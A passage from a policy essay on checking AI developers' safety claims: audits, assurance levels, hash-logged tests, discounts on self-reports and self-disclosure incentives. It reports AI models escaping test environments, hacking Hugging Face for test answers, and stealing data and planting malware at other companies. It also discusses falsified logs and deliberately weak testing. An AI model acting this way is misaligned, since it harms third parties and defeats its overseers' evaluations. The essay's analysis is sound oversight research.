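Inspectors could also draw up an account of computing time like the one for plutonium. If 10,000 chips run for 30 days, they provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the developer's declared work explains 6.9 million. The other 300,000 might be due to idle or broken chips, or to something the developer didn't declare. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the unexplained time is enough for about 4 × 10^23 operations, or 4% of the amount at which the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models begin to apply. The account could therefore rule out a secret run above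 that threshold, but not a few hundred unreported tests, which would be indistinguishable from idle time.

Counting chips is less informative than counting plutonium, because a chip training a dangerous model looks just like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors therefore need trustworthy digital records of what each chip ran. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and co-authors, proposes several largely independent safeguards, so that a state would have to defeat more than one to cheat. They include security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and co-authors, looks for methods that would still work if a state spent heavily on cheating and hiding it.

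Methods for using secure hardware to check AI work for a regulator or treaty are mostly plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that they still need research and development.

### What a regulator could use now

Hashes and tamper-evident logs need no special hardware, so a regulator could require them today. It could combine them with people on site in a fairly simple routine:

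1. Before each important test, the developer registers the hashes of the model, the test and the settings with an outside body.
2. When the test ends, it sends the hash of the full transcript.
3. The regulator chooses some of the registered tests at random, and its staff rerun them at the developer's offices, after checking that the model's hash matches.
4. The staff also make unannounced checks that the model serving customers has the hash that the developer registered.

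This would make it hard to rewrite a log, drop a registered result or test one model and sell another, without requiring the developer to send its weights anywhere. The main cost would be skilled staff. The six METR employees at Anthropic show that a developer can give outsiders this kind of access. The staff would still depend on the developer's computers to report the correct hash, though secure hardware could remove that weakness for models small enough to fit on one GPU.

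Outsiders can already use statistical tests to look for signs that a service offering an openly published model has swapped in a different one. For now, zero-knowledge proofs are practical only for short tests of fairly small models. Brundage and colleagues don't think audits can yet rule out serious deception by a company.

The routine also can't find a test that the developer never registered. Such a test would use too little computing to stand out in an account of chip-hours, so the regulator might hear about it only from an employee who had seen the result.

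## Should AI developers' self-audits be discounted by default?

A regulator that can rerun only a sample of a developer's tests must decide how far to trust the rest. It could doubt every self-report until someone has checked it, as the EU does with carbon emissions. It could trust self-reports by default, because developers know their own models best. Or it could grade evidence by how far someone was able to check it. Each approach has supporters, though many of them are really arguing about whether the law should require developers to hire auditors.

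### Doubting every report until someone checks it

Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of AI companies "checking their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice after regulators relied too heavily on Boeing to certify its own work. They also doubt that publishing more would solve the problem, because many of the details that matter for safety are confidential for good reasons and most readers couldn't interpret them.

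Brundage and colleagues extend this doubt to companies' internal audit departments. They consider these departments too close to the company to provide credible assurance, even if they are separate from the teams that build the products.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) add in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public has no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety practices from one with mediocre practices. If so, a regulator without other evidence has little choice but to treat the two alike.

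Some campaigners would also discount an outside audit if the company had hired the auditor. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) quotes the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, which argued that rules built mainly on internal or contracted audits tend to strengthen the biggest companies and weaken regulators.

The older cases give these critics considerable support. MORSECORP's cybersecurity score and the German banks' risk estimates were both wrong in the reporting company's favour, and in Gujarat a pass from a hired auditor was worth little more than no audit. But developers' scores on GPQA Diamond were only about a point higher than Epoch AI's, and European car makers overstated their carbon dioxide emissions when a higher figure would help them later. A default discount therefore makes sense only for claims that benefit the company making them,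 and its size will need to vary between claims.

### The industry's case for trusting insiders

By contrast, *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, says that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work, because internal teams know their systems deeply. It also explains why a failed replication may not be the developer's fault. To replicate a result, an outsider needs almost the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the marking rules, and the company may be unable to share some of these safely. Even with all of these, the results can differ because a model's answers vary from run to run.

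Business groups made similar arguments to the US government. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records that the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted companies to assess themselves, with no uniform requirement for outside assessments. The Developers Alliance thought accountability measures should be voluntary, and TechNet, a technology lobby group, called compulsory independent audits premature. Others cited the lack of agreed standards and the cost, which the US Chamber of Commerce put at "hundreds of thousands of dollars" per audit.

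Most of these comments are objections to compulsory audits. They don't show that an unchecked report deserves as much credit as a checked one. Even if no law should make a company hire an auditor, its customers may be right to doubt its claims until it does. The accountancy firm PwC, which sells audits, suggested a rule that would fit both views. Companies would have to disclose any outside assurance they had obtained or say that they had none.

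Insiders' better access is a strong reason to let them run tests, since outsiders often lack the data and the time, but it's a weaker reason to believe the results without a check. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that replication often reveals subtle problems, including mistakes in how the developer ran the original test. Anthropic's staff had excellent access to their own training records, but they didn't discover that their account of training pressure on Claude's reasoning might be wrong until METR asked about it.

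The shortage of outside evaluators is a more serious difficulty. The discount should end once a developer's claims are verified, but it becomes permanent if the developer can't find anyone to check them. Small defence contractors faced much the same problem when outside assessments were scarce and expensive. The shortage doesn't make unchecked claims more reliable, but it is a reason to train more evaluators and to use the existing ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

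NTIA recommended a mix of internal and independent evaluations, with outsiders perhaps necessary for the riskiest systems. The Forum's advice is fairly close in practice. It thinks outsiders may only need to confirm the developer's work when a model is far from a dangerous threshold, while models near or past one might also benefit from tests that use the outsiders' own methods.

### Four levels of assurance

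If checks vary so much in depth, verification is a matter of degree. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), each indicating how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. They adapted the idea from arms control and from financial auditing, which distinguishes between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance.

| Level | What the auditor can see | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
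|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable immediately |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, records of computing use, and staff in several departments | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
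| AAL-3 (high) | Everything, including all models' weights and any decision or process | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Everything, plus the hardware and surprise visits to sites | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

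An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It can't find abilities that only sophisticated methods reveal, or practices that differ from what the documents describe. The auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so the audit would miss any deliberate concealment.

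At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. This can reveal that the company worked carelessly or published only its best results. The auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it and that the areas it sampled are typical of the rest, so it would probably miss a secret training run.

AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs, through years of monitoring and the right to examine anything. The company being audited can't pay for the audit. It could still fool the auditors by tampering with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is meant to prevent this with several independently selected teams, checks on the chips, and rewards for whistleblowers. It should catch even fairly small hidden training runs, though not an entirely new method of evasion or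 an unknown flaw in long-trusted cryptography.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-1 costs about as much as the Chamber of Commerce estimated, but the Chamber's objection is weak for companies this large. A developer just big enough to need an audit under the Illinois law has revenue of $500 million, and $600,000 is about 0.1% of that. A start-up would find an audit much harder to afford.

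The levels also leave auditors some room for interpretation. Brundage and colleagues list private tests among the methods for AAL-1, but they count METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits even though METR ran no new tests for it. Two audits with the same label could therefore involve quite different work.

### When a company refuses access

A company could keep its auditor at a low level by refusing to show it more. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses without an adequate reason, auditors should draw an "adverse inference", meaning they should count the refusal against the company. A fair process would settle disputes over whether the reason was adequate.

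They present this as established practice and cite two financial auditing standards. Under those standards, though, an auditor who can't get enough evidence usually qualifies their opinion or declines to give one, which is milder than assuming the missing evidence is unfavorable.

How strongly a refusal suggests noncompliance depends on how often compliant developers would also refuse. Suppose a regulator thinks a developer is 80% likely to be complying with its safety rules. If 10% of compliant developers and 50% of noncompliant ones would refuse a particular verification request, a refusal should lower the regulator's estimate to 44%. But if the request would expose valuable training methods, perhaps 45% of compliant developers would refuse it. If the rate for noncompliant developers stayed at 50%, a refusal would lower the estimate only to 78%.

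It can be hard to judge whether to hold a developer's redactions against it. Anthropic had a plausible reason for redacting material about its accelerating research, but the redactions hid some of the evidence that mattered most to METR. An arbitrator who could read the redacted passages would be better placed than the public to decide.

### How much credit a level should earn

An assurance level describes the audit, so a regulator can't decide what to do with the result from the level alone. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. An AAL-2 audit might confirm a minor claim about staff training, while an AAL-1 audit might examine whether the model can help someone make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave open which level each use requires.

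A regulator would have to judge for itself which faults matter for the decision and whether this kind of audit could have found them. If it mainly worries that a developer made an honest mistake in a standard test, a clean AAL-1 audit could remove much of its doubt. But the same audit should hardly affect its view if it suspects the developer of hiding a model, because AAL-1 can't detect hidden models.

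The framework also gives no level to a developer's own report, however easy the report is to check. But a developer that registered every test in advance and gave outsiders the hashes of its logs would deserve more credit than one that published a single score. A regulator could add grades for unaudited reports, with higher grades for reports in which a lie would be easier to catch. Developers would then benefit from keeping good records even before an auditor was available.

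Credit from an audit should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes significantly.

### Why a discount might discourage honesty

Discounting self-audits by default could make developers less willing to report their own problems. Critics of self-audits can't easily dismiss this risk, because nearly everything the public knows about AI incidents inside companies comes from voluntary disclosure.

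Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when it pays to confess. In their model, an authority examines people with probability p and imposes a penalty s on anyone it catches. Someone who confesses pays a smaller penalty r, and the authority doesn't examine them. A person who cares only about the expected cost will confess if

r ≤ p × s

If the chance of an examination is 10% and the penalty is $10 million, a guilty company will confess as long as confessing costs it no more than $1 million. Setting the penalty for confessing at exactly $1 million doesn't encourage anyone to break the rules, because breaking them has the same expected cost as before. But the authority no longer has to examine the companies that confess, so it gets the same deterrence for less money. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, since they swap a small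 chance of a large penalty for a certain, smaller one.

Losing credit can act as an extra penalty for confessing. Suppose confessing to an incident would cost a developer $1 million, but the regulator would then distrust its other reports and delay its next model, costing it another $3 million. If staying silent has an expected cost of $1 million, the developer would stay silent, because confessing would cost $4 million in total.

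This is a strong argument against a discount that grows after a confession. It's a much weaker argument against a default discount, which applies whether or not the developer confesses and so doesn't change how confessing compares with staying silent. A default discount could still do some harm if it left candid companies with no more credit than secretive ones. The regulator can avoid this by accepting admissions in full and discounting only good news, and by imposing its harshest discount when an outsider finds something the developer knew about and didn't report.

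### Paying companies to look for problems

Kaplow and Shavell assume in their basic model that people know what they have done. They point out that in practice a firm may not realise that a chemical it uses is regulated. An AI developer may likewise have to run tests or search millions of logs before it learns that anything went wrong, and it can decide not to look.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's logs contain a serious violation, and the penalties are the same as before. These figures do not include the cost of a search.

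| What the developer does | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| Doesn't search | $200,000 |
| Searches, and confesses for $1 million if it finds something | $200,000 |
| Searches, and confesses for free | $0 |
| Searches, and hides what it finds | $600,000 |

In the last row, a discovery raises the assumed chance of getting caught from 10% to 30%. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a study of American environmental audits, explains that firms fear such an increase because, for example, a disgruntled employee might act on an investigation's findings.

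With a $1 million penalty for confessing, the developer does best by never searching, since a search costs money and saves nothing. If confession is free, the developer can justify spending up to $200,000 on the search. The penalty may therefore have to be lower to get honest companies to look for problems than to get them to confess the ones they find. But free confession also makes deliberate violations cheaper, so a regulator needs some way to keep companies from abusing it.

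The EPA has tried to balance these aims since 1995 with its Audit Policy. A normal penalty has one part for the seriousness of the violation and another that recovers the money the company saved by breaking the law. If a company finds a violation through a systematic search, reports it within 21 days and meets seven other conditions, the EPA waives all of the first part. If the company meets every condition except the systematic search, the EPA waives 75% of that part. It can still collect the second part, so a company can't count on keeping the profit from a violation.

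The other conditions limit abuse. The company must report the problem before a regulator would probably have found it, and must usually fix it within 60 days. Violations don't qualify if they are repeats, caused serious harm, or were found through monitoring that the law already required.

The EPA's self-disclosure policy has attracted many disclosures, but not necessarily the important ones. According to EHS Daily Advisor, nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, and the EPA refused relief because of serious harm or danger fewer than a dozen times. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* found that over 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. It suggested that some firms might be disclosing minor violations to distract regulators from larger ones.

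The EPA may not have checked the disclosures very carefully either. National Law Review reports that the agency's inspector general found inadequate controls over how it screened companies for eligibility and identified significant concerns such as possible crimes.

### Do firms that report themselves improve?

A regulator might reasonably trust a company more after it confesses to a violation, if confession usually leads to better behaviour. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) tested whether it does under the EPA's policy. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with similar ones that hadn't, based on industry and the previous two years' record of inspections, violations and enforcement. The full sample contained 19,986 facilities.

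They then counted accidents and other one-off events that released toxic chemicals, such as a ruptured tank. After a disclosure, these events fell by 20% compared with the matched facilities, or by about 0.35 a year from an average of 1.7. The EPA and state regulators also inspected the facilities that disclosed 17% less often.

But the improvement depended on the facility's earlier record:

| | Clean recent record | At least one recent citation |
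|---|---|---|
| Change in toxic releases after disclosure | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, which could be chance |
| Change in inspections | 23% fewer | No clear change |

A confession was thus a sign that a company with a good record would improve further, but it was little help in predicting how a company with a bad record would perform. Regulators seem to have realised this, because they inspected companies with bad records as often after a confession as before.

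This evidence has two weaknesses. Facilities chose whether to disclose, so the ones that did may have had managers who were already planning improvements. The data on releases also came from a database that companies fill in themselves. A facility that wanted to seem reformed could have left out some accidents, and fewer inspections would have made this harder to notice.

The published version of Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that disclosers also improved their legal compliance, which justified the lighter enforcement they received. Short's later work, described in *Virtue or Else* in Stanford Social Innovation Review, found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves if regulators monitored them, and that monitoring was more effective than warnings. Regulators should therefore be careful about rewarding disclosure by withdrawing inspectors.

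### Confessions by AI companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records. According to Freedman and Hadfield, it found that its models had hacked three other companies months earlier because a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. The models took data in one of these break-ins and installed malware in another.

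Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, these disclosures seem to deserve different amounts of credit for candour. Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity, so OpenAI ran a high risk of exposure if it stayed silent. Even a secretive company might have confessed in that position. Nobody had noticed Anthropic's incidents when they happened, and the company went looking for them without having been accused of anything. Anthropic therefore had less to gain from disclosing, which makes its disclosure better evidence of honesty.

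Anthropic's self-reporting is weaker evidence of its competence than of its honesty. The company had records of three break-ins for months without realising it. A regulator could trust Anthropic to report what it finds and still doubt that it finds everything. An outside check of its monitoring would reduce that doubt more than further promises to disclose.

OpenAI's announcement also prompted Anthropic's search, which uncovered other break-ins. If regulators had punished OpenAI heavily for coming forward, they might never have heard about them. Leniency toward a company that discloses an incident can therefore help reveal incidents at other companies.

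Neither company would clearly have qualified for relief under rules like the EPA's. Hugging Face might have told a regulator about OpenAI's incident first, and break-ins that steal data could count as serious harm, which those rules exclude. A rule for AI could waive that exclusion when a company reports quickly and pays the victims' costs, because regulators most need to know about the most harmful incidents. It should probably keep the exclusion for repeated violations, so that a company can't get relief for the same failure every year.

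Such a rule would also need a deadline that companies can't avoid by delaying their investigation. The EPA's 21 days begin when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis to think a violation may have occurred. Evidence of an AI incident may sit in a log for months before anyone reads it, so a developer could postpone the deadline by not reading its logs. Requiring regular searches would prevent this, but under the EPA's approach a company would then get no leniency for what those searches found.

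### A flat discount and a shrinking one

Suppose three developers each run a hacking test 1,000 times and report how often their model succeeded. A model with a success rate above 10% needs extra safeguards, and one above 20% can't go on sale yet. The first developer honestly reports a rate of 2%. The other two have riskier models that succeed 12% of the time. One reports 12%, while the other rewrites 100 successful logs as failures and reports 2%.

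Under a flat discount, the regulator adds ten percentage points to every reported rate. Under a shrinking discount, it starts with the same ten points and then reruns randomly chosen attempts to see whether the logs are true. After n reruns without a false log, it adds only the largest share of false logs that it would still have had a 5% chance of missing:

addition = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This applies the nuclear inspectors' sampling rule in reverse. The addition is five points after 59 clean reruns and one point after 299. If the reruns reveal false logs, the addition grows to the largest share of false logs that is plausible given the sample, by the same standard.

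| Developer | True rate | Reported rate | Rate with the flat discount | Rate after 59 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, safer model | 2% | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| Honest, riskier model | 12% | 12% | 22% | 17% |
| Dishonest, riskier model | 12% | 2% | 12% | about 21% |

The dishonest developer gains the most from the flat discount. It can sell its model with extra safeguards, while the honest developer of an equally risky model can't sell at all. The developer of the safer model must also add safeguards it doesn't need. Each of them would have been better off reporting a lower number.

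The shrinking discount reverses this. The safer model goes on sale without extra safeguards, the risky model whose developer reported honestly goes on sale with them, and the dishonest developer has to wait. The last figure assumes the 59 reruns expose six false logs, which is about what the regulator should expect. The chance that they would expose none is 0.2%.

If a developer rewrote ten logs, 59 reruns would more likely than not miss all of them. But the rewriting would lower its reported rate by only one point, and the regulator would still add five. The discount that remains after checking therefore covers the small lies that sampling tends to miss.

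The regulator could improve the flat discount by accepting any reported rate above 10% without adjustment, since a developer has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its model is. The honest developer of the riskier model would then be assigned 12% instead of 22%. This removes the penalty for honesty but doesn't reward it, because the dishonest developer is also assigned 12%.

Shrinking the discount takes staff and computing power, and the number of reruns needed hardly depends on the developer's size. If companies had to pay for the reruns, 59 long hacking attempts might be a trivial expense for OpenAI but a large one for a start-up. An honest start-up could then be left with the full ten-point discount because it couldn't afford them. A common fund that charged developers according to their revenue would avoid this.

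Reruns also reduce doubt only about what they check, which may not include whether the developer's tools were good enough. Imagine a fourth developer whose model would succeed 12% of the time with good tools but only 2% with the basic ones the developer chose. Its logs are all genuine, so the regulator would find nothing wrong in 59 reruns with the same tools and would count the rate as 7%. If the regulator's staff used better tools of their own for those 59 attempts, they should expect about seven successes instead of one. When a developer would like its model to fail a test, the regulator shouldn't shrink the discount until someone else has tried hard to make the model succeed.
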